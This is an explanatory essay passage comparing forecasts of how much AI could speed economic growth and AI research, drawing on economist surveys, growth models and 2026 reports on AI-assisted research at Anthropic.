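Most economists don't expect anything close to a hundredfold gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises a survey of 69 leading economists, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. The economists' median forecast was that the American economy would grow by 2.5% a year. They gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI could run companies and robots could do nearly all industrial work. Their median growth forecast for that scenario was 3.5% a year. By 2050 the extra point of growth would make the economy 25% larger than in their main forecast. For a hundredfold gap to open in 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

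The economists' reasons were mostly about delay. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Some also expected growth to be limited by work that still needs people. These are good reasons to doubt very fast growth soon after a breakthrough, but weaker reasons to expect growth of only 3.5% by 2050 in a world where robots do nearly all industrial work, since there would have been 20 years to build the factories. The economists were also very unsure, typically giving an 80% range of 1% to 7% for that scenario.

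An earlier RAND model gives a figure in between. It suggests that adopting AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points a year faster. If one country had all of that extra growth and its rival had none, the leader's economy would roughly double relative to its rival's over 20 years.

Other economists think much faster growth is possible. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study two feedback loops. Discoveries in one field speed up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years.

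An intelligence explosion confined to software would probably end sooner. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a 50% chance that better software alone could keep progress accelerating, compared with 65% for better chip technology alone and 80% for producing more chips. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, expect a software explosion to fizzle out eventually. Rivals that reached the same limits a few months later would have equally good AI, so the leader would stay ahead only if it had already turned its temporary advantage into factories, chips or territory.

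By 2026 AI was clearly speeding up AI research, though by less than these scenarios require. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of whether Anthropic's AI could choose the next step at difficult points in real research. The AI matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

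METR's similar estimate in October implies that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. With 1.7 instead of 4 in Sytsma's calculation, the technology gap would widen by about 0.12 a year, giving the leader roughly a twelvefold advantage after 20 years. The speed-up is still rising, so the leader's advantage could be much larger. But the calculation assumes that AI doesn't speed up the follower's research at all. If AI made the follower's progress 1.5 times as fast, the leader's advantage after 20 years would be only about twofold.
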